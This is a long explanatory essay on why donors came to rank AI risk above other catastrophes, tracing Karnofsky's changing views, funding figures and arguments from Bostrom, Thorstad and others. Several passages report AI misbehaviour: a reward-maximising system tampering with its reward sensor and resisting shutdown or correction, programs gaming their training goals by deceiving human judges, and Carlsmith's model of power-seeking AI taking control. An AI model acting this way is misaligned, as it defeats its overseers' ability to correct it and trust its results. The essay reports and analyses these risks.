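Karnofsky first objected to the institute's plan to build a "Friendly" AGI, one with goals that suit humanity. He imagined that its researchers wrote a formal proof that their design was safe, had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check it, and switched the machine on. He put the chance of a disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the programmers might have chosen values with terrible unforeseen consequences, or the machine might have the right values but a false picture of the world. Cryptographers still find errors in their proofs of security after decades of practice, and the institute would have no practice. If Karnofsky was right, AI was more dangerous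 than the institute supposed, because its remedy would fail too.

His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then takes it. A tool makes the same calculation but shows people the answer and lets them decide. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way and that AGI probably could as well. A tool AGI might also help people work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of AGI by assuming it would be an agent.

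He had heard several replies. Some people said a machine that improves itself must become an agent, but he thought a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and stop. Others said a tool would have to act in the world to collect data. He answered that it could report what data it needed and let people decide whether to collect it. He came closest to accepting the reply that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. But he thought anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so it would be better to work on stopping such people.

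Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this too vague to rule out a tool. Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, thanking Karnofsky for a detailed and helpful critique. A tool is probably less safe than Karnofsky's example suggests. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but people may be unable to check a superintelligence's plan for an economy. Since a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, a programmer could also turn one into the other by telling the machine to carry out its own plan.

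Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario needed too many things to happen. It involved a sudden jump to AGI, whereas he expected specialised systems to overtake people in one field after another. Those systems might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or programmers might make AI safe in the course of making it work, since they judge a product like Apple's Siri by whether it helps people. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

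Karnofsky gave the institute's theory less than a 10% chance of mattering and a Friendly AGI less than a 10% chance of turning out well. He did not combine the two figures, but together they imply that the institute's main plan had less than a 1% chance of working, even assuming the institute could build an AGI first.

In 2012 he mentioned some more common doubts only briefly. AGI might be a long way off or less powerful than the institute feared, and a hostile one might prefer to bargain with people. He pointed out that humans would like to be rid of mosquitoes but have not managed it, and would probably accept an honest deal with them if one were possible. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections.

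He also had complaints about the institute itself:

- It had no impressive endorsements. Supporters named Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had heard both speak and thought they disagreed with the institute's views.
- It rarely tested itself against measurable goals.
- Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, without much evidence.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or safety theory.
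- In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct (especially those about past competence) or had not yet been clearly answered.

Some donors said the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. If a big enough promise can outweigh any doubt, anyone willing to make one can take the money. Yudkowsky, who invented the term, rejected the argument too.

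Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to save their money for better organisations. He considered the cause itself promising and planned to investigate it.

### Comparing catastrophes

That investigation became part of Open Philanthropy, which at first operated inside GiveWell. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) contains its first ranking. Alexander Berger defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could change humanity's very long-term path for the worse. His definition covered both human extinction and a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards, so he was comparing a wider class of disasters than existential risks.

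He first set aside most natural dangers. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting 300,000 years. Its survival suggests that the natural risk is lower, though this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe extinction. Estimates for particular dangers were also low. Astronomers had found nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth, leaving a roughly 1 in 100,000 chance of a possible global catastrophe from an asteroid in the next century. A volcanic eruption big enough to ruin harvests around the world was more likely, at under 1%, but nobody knew how to prevent one.

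Berger ranked biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third. Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight. The table combines his assessment with an update that Open Philanthropy published in March 2015. Neither included numerical scores.

| Risk | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Natural pandemics are a likely threat now, and engineered ones may be worse later | Governments could prepare much better, but the best grants were not obvious | About $5 billion from the US government in 2012, very little from foundations |
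| Geoengineering | It might be needed if climate change is worse than expected, and countries might fight over it | Scientists wanted to do research and lacked money, but the research might weaken efforts to cut emissions | About $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments |
| AI | Possibly extreme, though most AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful agents | Few groups could use the money, and useful work might not yet be possible | Very little philanthropy in 2014, but Musk's $10 million made this less clear in 2015 |
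| Nuclear weapons | As extreme as the three above | Open Philanthropy was still looking for gaps that a donor could fill | Tens of millions of dollars a year from philanthropists |

Open Philanthropy stopped prioritising nuclear weapons because other donors already funded work on them. Berger did not claim that the weapons were less dangerous than AI.

Berger and Karnofsky disagreed about AI. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, and guessed that Open Philanthropy would spend less on AI than on the other two causes. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI substantially more promising. He thought the stakes justified some work even if it had a low chance of helping. He wanted to know whether researchers neglected the subject because they had good reason to think it could wait or simply because nobody had taken it up, and he guessed it was the latter.

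In 2015 Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity at the top and put AI in the second tier, alongside geoengineering and solar storms that might damage power grids. It considered biosecurity the risk most likely to cause a massive disruption to civilisation, with the possible exception of AI. The ranking also reflected where it could usefully hire somebody that year. Biosecurity was a large and complicated field that could keep a full-time specialist busy, while AI safety had few organisations to fund, and Musk might already have given them enough.

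### The decision of 2016

Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that AI would be a major priority. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the technology's effects, so a collection of specialised systems could meet it without any of them being an AGI.

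Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He held this estimate with only moderate confidence but was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that such a chance made the cause exceptionally important. He could think of no other development that was as likely to transform the world so soon and had such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes. This is the closest he came to ranking AI first, but his claim was about the stakes and timing, and he did not say that AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

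Karnofsky distinguished misuse from accidents. A dictator or terrorist might misuse AI to develop a devastating weapon. An accident might happen because the machine did exactly what its programmers had specified. His example was a system that learns by maximising a reward, such as the score in a video game. If it became capable enough and had access to the real world, it could alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always showed the maximum, and then stop people from switching it off or correcting it. A weaker version might pass every test because it had not yet found out how to do this. Karnofsky thought a global catastrophe of this kind was fairly unlikely, since people would take precautions, but likely enough to matter.

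AI also seemed neglected. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor giving on that scale to reduce the risks. His biggest doubt was about tractability, because he had long believed that transformative AI would look so different from existing systems that early safety research would be wasted. He found this argument less convincing now that he took a 20-year timescale seriously, and researchers had shown him technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever the technology arrived.

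At first, Open Philanthropy gave the cause priority for staff time, which was scarcer than money. Someone ranking its causes by 2016 spending could easily have missed the decision. Karnofsky wasn't sure he would find any large grants to make that year. Across all causes, Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities, according to a recorded talk (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

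He had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making an effort to include sceptics, and 25 had agreed. Most had spent little time on the subject, and most of those who had views generally supported the plan. This sample probably overstates researchers' support, because several well-known researchers whom he expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. He admitted that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber" of its own advisers and effective altruists.

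Karnofsky expected progress in AI to do more good than harm and feared that exaggerated warnings would lead to regulation too soon. He did not share the hostility to AI development that some institutes later showed.

### What he withdrew and what he kept

Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) summarises how his views had changed. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details.

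He largely gave up his belief that an important subject would have its own experts, and that their silence implied good counterarguments. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking foolish, and had no particular argument against it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the most dramatic test. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that making a machine's goals match human values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. He had thought his argument about tools and agents was the most likely reason for researchers' lack of interest, but none of them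 used it. A conference in Puerto Rico a few months later, held by the Future of Life Institute, convinced him that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

This was a good reason for Karnofsky to drop his old assumption, but weaker support for the opposite view. If most AI researchers had barely considered the subject, their failure to refute Bostrom is little evidence that he was right. Karnofsky's case for action therefore rests mostly on his own judgement of the arguments and on the views of the few experts who had examined them.

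He softened the objection about tools but did not drop it. Reinforcement learning, the most exciting method of the time, trains a system by rewarding its actions, so an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. Modern systems were also much harder to inspect than he had expected. He still thought the tool approach might work, but now saw a greater risk that it would not.

He also abandoned much of the third objection when he accepted that safety research could be useful before anyone knew what transformative AI would look like, but he did not take back the first. Being more worried about AI does not make it easier to believe that a team could write down the right goals, switch on a superintelligence and get a good result, and Open Philanthropy planned to fund many kinds of research on the problem rather than a single attempt to solve it.

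The institute, by then called MIRI, had become better run and more focused, and Open Philanthropy later became one of its main donors. Karnofsky still rejected arguments from tiny probabilities, but he had learned that leading staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did not rely on such arguments and were usually willing to defend a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

Karnofsky's general outlook had also changed. In 2007 he had believed that useful ideas almost always come from trying something, seeing how it goes and trying again, but nobody can try again after extinction. Then he read more history. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple principles that slavery should be abolished and women should have equal rights, long before most people agreed. Laboratories such as Bell Labs had made great discoveries through long-term bets with little competition. Karnofsky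 called his reasons for changing his mind "far from conclusive". He knew that such a list might favour the successes, and he still thought effective altruists gave too little weight to practical feedback.

One of Karnofsky's housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky accepted that his social circle had influenced him but considered it a minor factor.

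### Larger grants and longer reports

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, three times what Musk had given the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021. Open Philanthropy hoped mainly to influence how OpenAI handled safety from the inside, much as Tallinn hoped to do through his investments. In a 2017 talk, Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, still described AI as an area that took a lot of senior staff time (Dewey, 2017, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*).

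Open Philanthropy's researchers then examined the assumptions behind the decision. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. In 2021 Tom Davidson ignored most of the evidence about how AI was progressing and based his estimate on how often ambitious research programmes succeed in a given period. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, close to Karnofsky's "at least 10%" for transformative AI by the same year.

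Neither report estimates the danger. Joe Carlsmith did so in 2021, for the particular case in which AI systems seek power and people lose control of them. He divided the path to disaster into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

1. By 2070 people can build capable AI systems that make plans and act on them: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
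3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the dangerous systems seek power and do enormous damage: 65%.
5. They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Each figure is a personal judgement, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the third were 80%, the result would double to about 10%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

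Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his essay *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. In November 2025 the organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving, as part of an effort to advise donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Berger, who was less convinced about AI than Karnofsky in 2014, now runs it.

### How much goes to AI

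In 2014 Berger thought American philanthropists gave hundreds of millions of dollars a year to work on climate change and tens of millions to nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received as much as $10 million. These figures were impressions, and they left out governments, which spent vastly more on biosecurity than any donor did.

AI has since overtaken biosecurity as a funding priority among the donors who worry most about existential risk. The sums below cover different periods and kinds of giving, so they cannot simply be added.

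| Funder | Period | Money for AI | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Recent years | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Grants from its AI programme | Grants to effective altruist groups that also recruit people for AI work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | About $30 million | The AI share, about 86%, of $34.9 million in grant rounds | Tallinn's other gifts |
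| FTX Future Fund | February to June 2022 | Part of $132 million | Grants and investments in all its causes, including promises | Later promises |
| Future of Life Institute | 2026 | Up to $8 million | One advertising campaign | Research grants and other work paid for from Buterin's gift |

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone gave at least three times as much to AI work as Berger thought all philanthropists were giving in 2014. About nine-tenths of the fund's money for catastrophic risks went to AI, and roughly $2.4 million went to biosecurity. The Future of Life Institute spends nearly all its money on AI.

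Coefficient Giving's spending is less concentrated. It has a large biosecurity programme, and much of its money has gone to GiveWell's charities, which mainly prevent deaths from diseases such as malaria. By 2024 Open Philanthropy's AI programme page listed more than 240 grants, but the number of grants can be a poor guide to spending, since one of them was the $30 million for OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's spending suggests that it considers AI one of the best uses of money, but its donors also fund work that has little to do with extinction.

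The MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear security, decided in 2021 to leave the field. That weakens the reason Open Philanthropy gave in 2014 for passing over nuclear weapons, which was that others were already funding the work.

### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, Open Philanthropy seemed likely to have a rival. In February, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it. By the end of June, it had committed about $132 million to AI safety, biosecurity, effective altruist groups and other causes. That was nearly three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in its rounds from 2019 to 2022.

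FTX went bankrupt in November. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Recipients had already hired people and signed leases, expecting the money to continue. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and some organisations returned money for FTX's creditors. The collapse left far less money for work on AI risk and made the remaining groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

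### New money from AI companies

The next large source of money is the AI industry. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of the company. The foundation said it would start by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how much each cause would get or how quickly. If a tenth went to AI resilience, that would be $2.5 billion, more than 80 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI work in 2025.

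Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Many of the company's employees have also pledged to donate shares. How much these pledges are worth will depend on the share price when the owners can sell, and not all of the pledges are for a specific cause. Some of the money will presumably go to global health or animal welfare, which many effective altruists also support.

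Whether the new donors should fund AI safety depends partly on what others have funded by then. A few billion dollars from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders would raise the same doubt as Musk's gift did in 2015, but on a much larger scale. By the test of neglectedness, a donor who fears AI most might then do more good by funding work on pandemics or nuclear war.

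## What is the argument for putting AI first?

The case for putting AI first is that an extra dollar or hour spent on making AI safe protects humanity's future more than the same effort spent on any other danger. People who make this case usually rely on six premises:

1. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, would be far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors who can rebuild.
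2. AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone, while nuclear war and climate change probably could not.
3. This may happen within decades.
4. Few people work on preventing it.
5. Work done now reduces the danger.
6. Well-made AI would help with the other dangers, while removing the others would leave the danger from AI.

The premise that work done now reduces the danger has the weakest support, because some AI safety work may have sped up AI development. Someone who cares only about people alive today can drop the premise about extinction and still have a strong reason to work on AI, but AI then ranks above nuclear war by a much smaller margin.

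### Why the last 1% of deaths would matter most

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so extinction would prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history. Tallinn used this comparison in his Future of Life Institute interview to explain why nuclear war was not among his top three risks, although he credited it to Bertrand Russell.

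Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a paper that appeared in the journal Global Policy in 2013, put numbers on the loss. He supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so cutting the risk of extinction by that much would save, in expectation:

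10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

"In expectation" means that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives counts the same as saving a hundred million lives for certain. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that malaria nets could save a life for about $5,000. At that price, saving a hundred million people would cost about $500 billion.

This was Bostrom's most conservative estimate. If people settle other star systems and minds can run on computers, he thinks the future could hold at least 10⁵² lives. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, a far smaller reduction in the risk would be worth more than saving a billion people.

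Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb called "maxipok". Under this rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This differs from the more familiar advice to choose the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so anyone who followed that advice would have to act as if it were coming.

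Maxipok ignores differences between one OK outcome and another. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives a case in which this leads to the wrong choice. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the whole future 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. The future would be worth 95% of its full value with the government and an average of 99% without it, but under Maxipok the government would still be the better choice.

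Bostrom's rule works if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless. He suggested that this may be so, because any sufficiently good civilisation might eventually find its way to the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally right and not care. This objection affects what kind of AI work people should do more than whether they should do it, since the essay gives the arrival of AGI as one of its main examples of a moment when values and power could become fixed. Someone who accepts the objection would work on who controls AI as well as on whether humanity survives it.

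People can also think extinction is uniquely bad without adding up future lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that people owe some loyalty to. Others may feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These views support Parfit's conclusion, but they don't produce a number like 10¹⁶, so they can't show that a tiny reduction in the risk matters more than saving a million people now.

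### Could AI do what nuclear war probably could not?

The main reason to think AI could kill everyone is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would plan better than anyone who tried to stop it. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* adds some evidence from existing systems of how the wrong goals arise. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another used a camera trick to make human judges believe a robot hand was doing its task. Researchers trained a third to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, and when they moved the coin, the program still went as far right as it could.

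None of these programs did much harm, because people could switch them off or correct them. The examples are good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that a system could take over the world, which also requires abilities these programs lacked.

A nuclear war could kill billions, mostly through famine, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that such a famine would kill 5.5 billion people after a war between the United States and Russia. Shulman expects fewer deaths, but still billions. Either way, many people would survive. Toby Ord, whose book Tallinn relied on, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at about 0.1%. He apparently thinks that only about one such war in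 fifty would destroy humanity's potential. He also puts the existential risk from climate change at about 0.1%. Warming of 10 to 20°C might cause extinction, but that much warming might require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth.

These figures may be too low, for a reason Bostrom himself gives. When an analysis shows that a disaster is extremely unlikely, much of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the chance that a nuclear winter kills everyone is one in a million according to climate models, but there is a 1% chance that the models contain a serious mistake and a 5% chance of extinction if they do. The overall chance is then about one in 2,000, or 500 times the original figure. That would still be far below most estimates for AI, but it is a reason to say that a nuclear winter "probably could not" kill everyone, rather than that it "could not".

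Timing matters because a near danger cannot be left to later generations, who will be richer and know more. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Shulman and Thornley point out that the computing power used to train AI models doubled about every six months during the boom in machine learning, much faster than before 2010. If transformative AI is coming soon, work on its risks is more urgent but has less time to succeed.

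Many sceptics doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. If an AI's first improvement to itself takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two years. If each instead takes 50% longer than the one before, the first ten will take 113 years. Good's argument does not show which is more likely. Tallinn believes that AI would run at least a million times faster than people, and so could do a year's thinking in about half a minute. But it would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips.

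The case for putting AI first does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because companies and armies could gradually hand decisions to machines until people could no longer regain control, as Tallinn fears. But a slow change would probably produce accidents that people could learn from, so doubts about an explosion are a reason to lower the estimate of the danger.

### What an extra dollar buys

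The value of an extra dollar spent on a cause is the product of the cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness. A cause becomes less neglected as spending on it grows, so new funding can change which of two causes ranks higher even if the dangers stay the same.

The table uses imaginary figures to compare how an extra $1 million would affect the risks from AI and from pandemics, assuming that a 1% rise in spending on either danger removes a thousandth of the risk.

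| | Existential risk | Yearly spending | Rise in spending from an extra $1 million | Cut in existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | $0.5 billion | 0.2% | 6 in a million |
| Pandemics | 1% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| AI after a tenfold rise in spending | 3% | $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.6 in a million |

At first, an extra $1 million does six times as much good if donors spend it on AI rather than pandemics. After the tenfold rise in AI spending, it does more good if they spend it on pandemics, even though AI is still three times as dangerous. Pandemics become the better use of the money once spending on AI passes $3 billion. If the new money had already made AI somewhat safer, there would be less risk left to remove, and an extra $1 million for AI would do even less good.

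The sums that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders may give are large enough to cause such a reversal. People disagree about what to count, so it is hard to say when it would happen. An AI company's research on keeping its chatbot polite could be safety work or ordinary product development. Most government spending on biosecurity is for diseases that could never threaten humanity's survival, so pandemics may be more neglected as an existential risk than it appears from the budgets. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk, which suggests all of these dangers are neglected but does not help to choose between them.

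### Has the work made AI safer?

The example assumes that money spent on AI reduces the risk. Nobody has been able to check this, because there has been no AI catastrophe and nobody can count the ones that research prevented. Tallinn sees progress in researchers' opinions, though persuading researchers that there is a problem is easier than solving it. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI researchers had been very dismissive of the danger when he began, more than ten years earlier, but that by 2021 capable young ones readily accepted that there was an alignment problem.

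Better safety methods may also encourage people to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes this point about selfish developers, who may accept large risks to everyone else. Suppose a company will launch a powerful system as soon as the chance of disaster falls to 10%. If a new method cuts the chance from 20% to 10%, the company launches now. Without it, the company would have waited, and somebody might have found a better method.

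The more serious charge is that people who feared AI helped to bring it about. Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy all helped companies trying to build it, through introductions, investments or grants. Tallinn replies that the companies would have found the money elsewhere.

That reply may be right in each case, but it is harder to believe that all this help together made no difference. If it brought powerful AI forward by even one year, the world lost a year to prepare. When work on a problem does more harm than good, its tractability is negative, so multiplying it by a larger danger makes the result worse. Donors who take the charge seriously have a reason to prefer work that is unlikely to speed AI up, such as preparing treaties or ways to monitor data centres.

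### Small chances and vast stakes

Bostrom's calculation can seem like Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough promised reward outweighs any doubt about receiving it. He admits in a footnote that very small chances and infinite values raise unsolved problems. People who put AI first generally reply that they think the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 1%, so their argument doesn't rely on tiny chances.

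That answer is incomplete, because one donor's effect on the risk may still be tiny. In the example above, $1 million changes the chance of survival by six in a million. But small individual effects are normal in any large common effort. One taxpayer's contribution to a sea wall will almost certainly not be what stops a flood, yet the wall may still be a good investment. The objection is much stronger against a claim that a donation cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth, because nobody could have any evidence that it achieves even that much.

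Another solution is to assume a limit on how much value a future can have. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future with a hundred billion people living freely and happily at any one time, with almost no suffering. Few people would give up that future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If there is such a limit, 10⁵² lives are not vastly better than 10¹⁶, and the most extreme calculations are no longer persuasive, though extinction would still be a terrible loss.

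### If every century is dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count as much as present ones. In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that the more dangerous the world is, the weaker the case for reducing existential risk becomes. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

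*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If existential risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of this century, compared with nearly a thousand times if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose that people halve the risk in this century but cannot affect the risk in later ones. If the risk was 20%, their chance of surviving the century rises by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, counting the present one. If the risk was 2%, their chance rises by one point, and survival is worth fifty centuries. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century in either case, and even removing it completely for a hundred years is worth only one century. This also weakens Parfit's comparison considerably. At a 20% risk, and with about as many people in each century as now, the gap between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone would be about four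 times the gap between peace and the 99% war, not millions of times.

More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount and the risk is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth about the same.

Thorstad thinks the best answer to this problem is the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Humanity may be in unusual danger now but much safer later if it survives. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the hypothesis is true and the risk is 20% a century until the perils end.

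| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument requires the period of high risk to be short and the safety afterwards to be nearly complete. Thorstad illustrates this by comparing two groups of people. The first group has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but anyone who survives has a long life ahead. The second faces the same danger every day for a year. It makes sense for the first group to do almost anything to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

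Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the current period of high existential risk to end soon. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts, but in that model the danger comes from consumption, while the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a machine that could control all life on Earth would probably not be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's argument but also suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

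The obvious candidate is a well-made superintelligence, which Tallinn calls a "meta technology". Within a single century, its help with the other dangers adds fairly little to the case for putting AI first. In the pandemic example, even an AI that removed all pandemic risk would raise the total reduction in risk from about three percentage points to about four. Over thousands of centuries, that help could matter enormously, because it might end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated to settle in one paper, so he leaves the most relevant reply to his argument unanswered.

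The reply has drawbacks, however. It supports building a good superintelligence, and a permanent ban would give up the benefit. The version Thorstad mentions would also put civilisation under the control of one entity, which is close to the world government that Thiel fears.

Thorstad (2023) makes a related objection to Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. To have even that small a chance of lasting the full billion years, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. If the risk is now around 20% per century, every century would have to become about a hundred thousand times safer. A reduction in risk that sounds trivial is therefore far beyond what anyone alive could achieve, unless the risk is going to fall that low anyway.

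Even if Thorstad is entirely right, AI does not drop below pandemics as a priority, because in his simple model a one-percentage-point reduction in this century's risk is worth the same whichever danger it comes from. His argument weakens the case for both causes relative to malaria nets. It also narrows the gap between the importance of preventing extinction and that of preventing a war that leaves survivors.

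### If only people alive today count

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% chance that at least one of them kills five billion people or more in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Since at least five of the world's nine billion people would die, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The result depends on Ord's guesses, but it would still be alarming if they were several times too high.

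Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because the longtermist one has implications that voters would not accept. A government that took Bostrom's calculation literally would demand extreme sacrifices from its voters for tiny cuts in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. It would mainly leave out refuges to help civilisation recover, which do little for people alive today.

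A person who takes this view can drop the premise that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, which removes most of the contrast between AI and nuclear war. On Ord's figures, AI is about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But if a nuclear war would kill five of today's eight billion people and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, AI's expected death toll is only about three times as high. AI's toll would be lower still if the machines took power and let people live. With a difference this small, the next dollar could easily do more good if spent on preventing nuclear war.

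The other premises remain, and the one about timing becomes more important, because a disaster 150 years away would kill nobody now alive. In the example above, $1 million spent on AI cut the risk by six in a million. That would save an expected 48,000 or so people alive today, at about $21 each. The figures are invented, but spending on AI would have to be about 240 times less effective than this before malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved, did more good.

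Counting only the living also makes building AI more attractive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day. He finds a risk of up to 97% acceptable if AI would let people live for many centuries, but only up to 33% if it would raise their remaining years from 40 to 60. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied online to criticism of his paper, writing that he would not defend the narrow view that counts only the living as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Someone who adopted the narrow view could consistently give all their money to AI safety and still oppose the long halt that MIRI wants.

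## Do the probability estimates put AI first?

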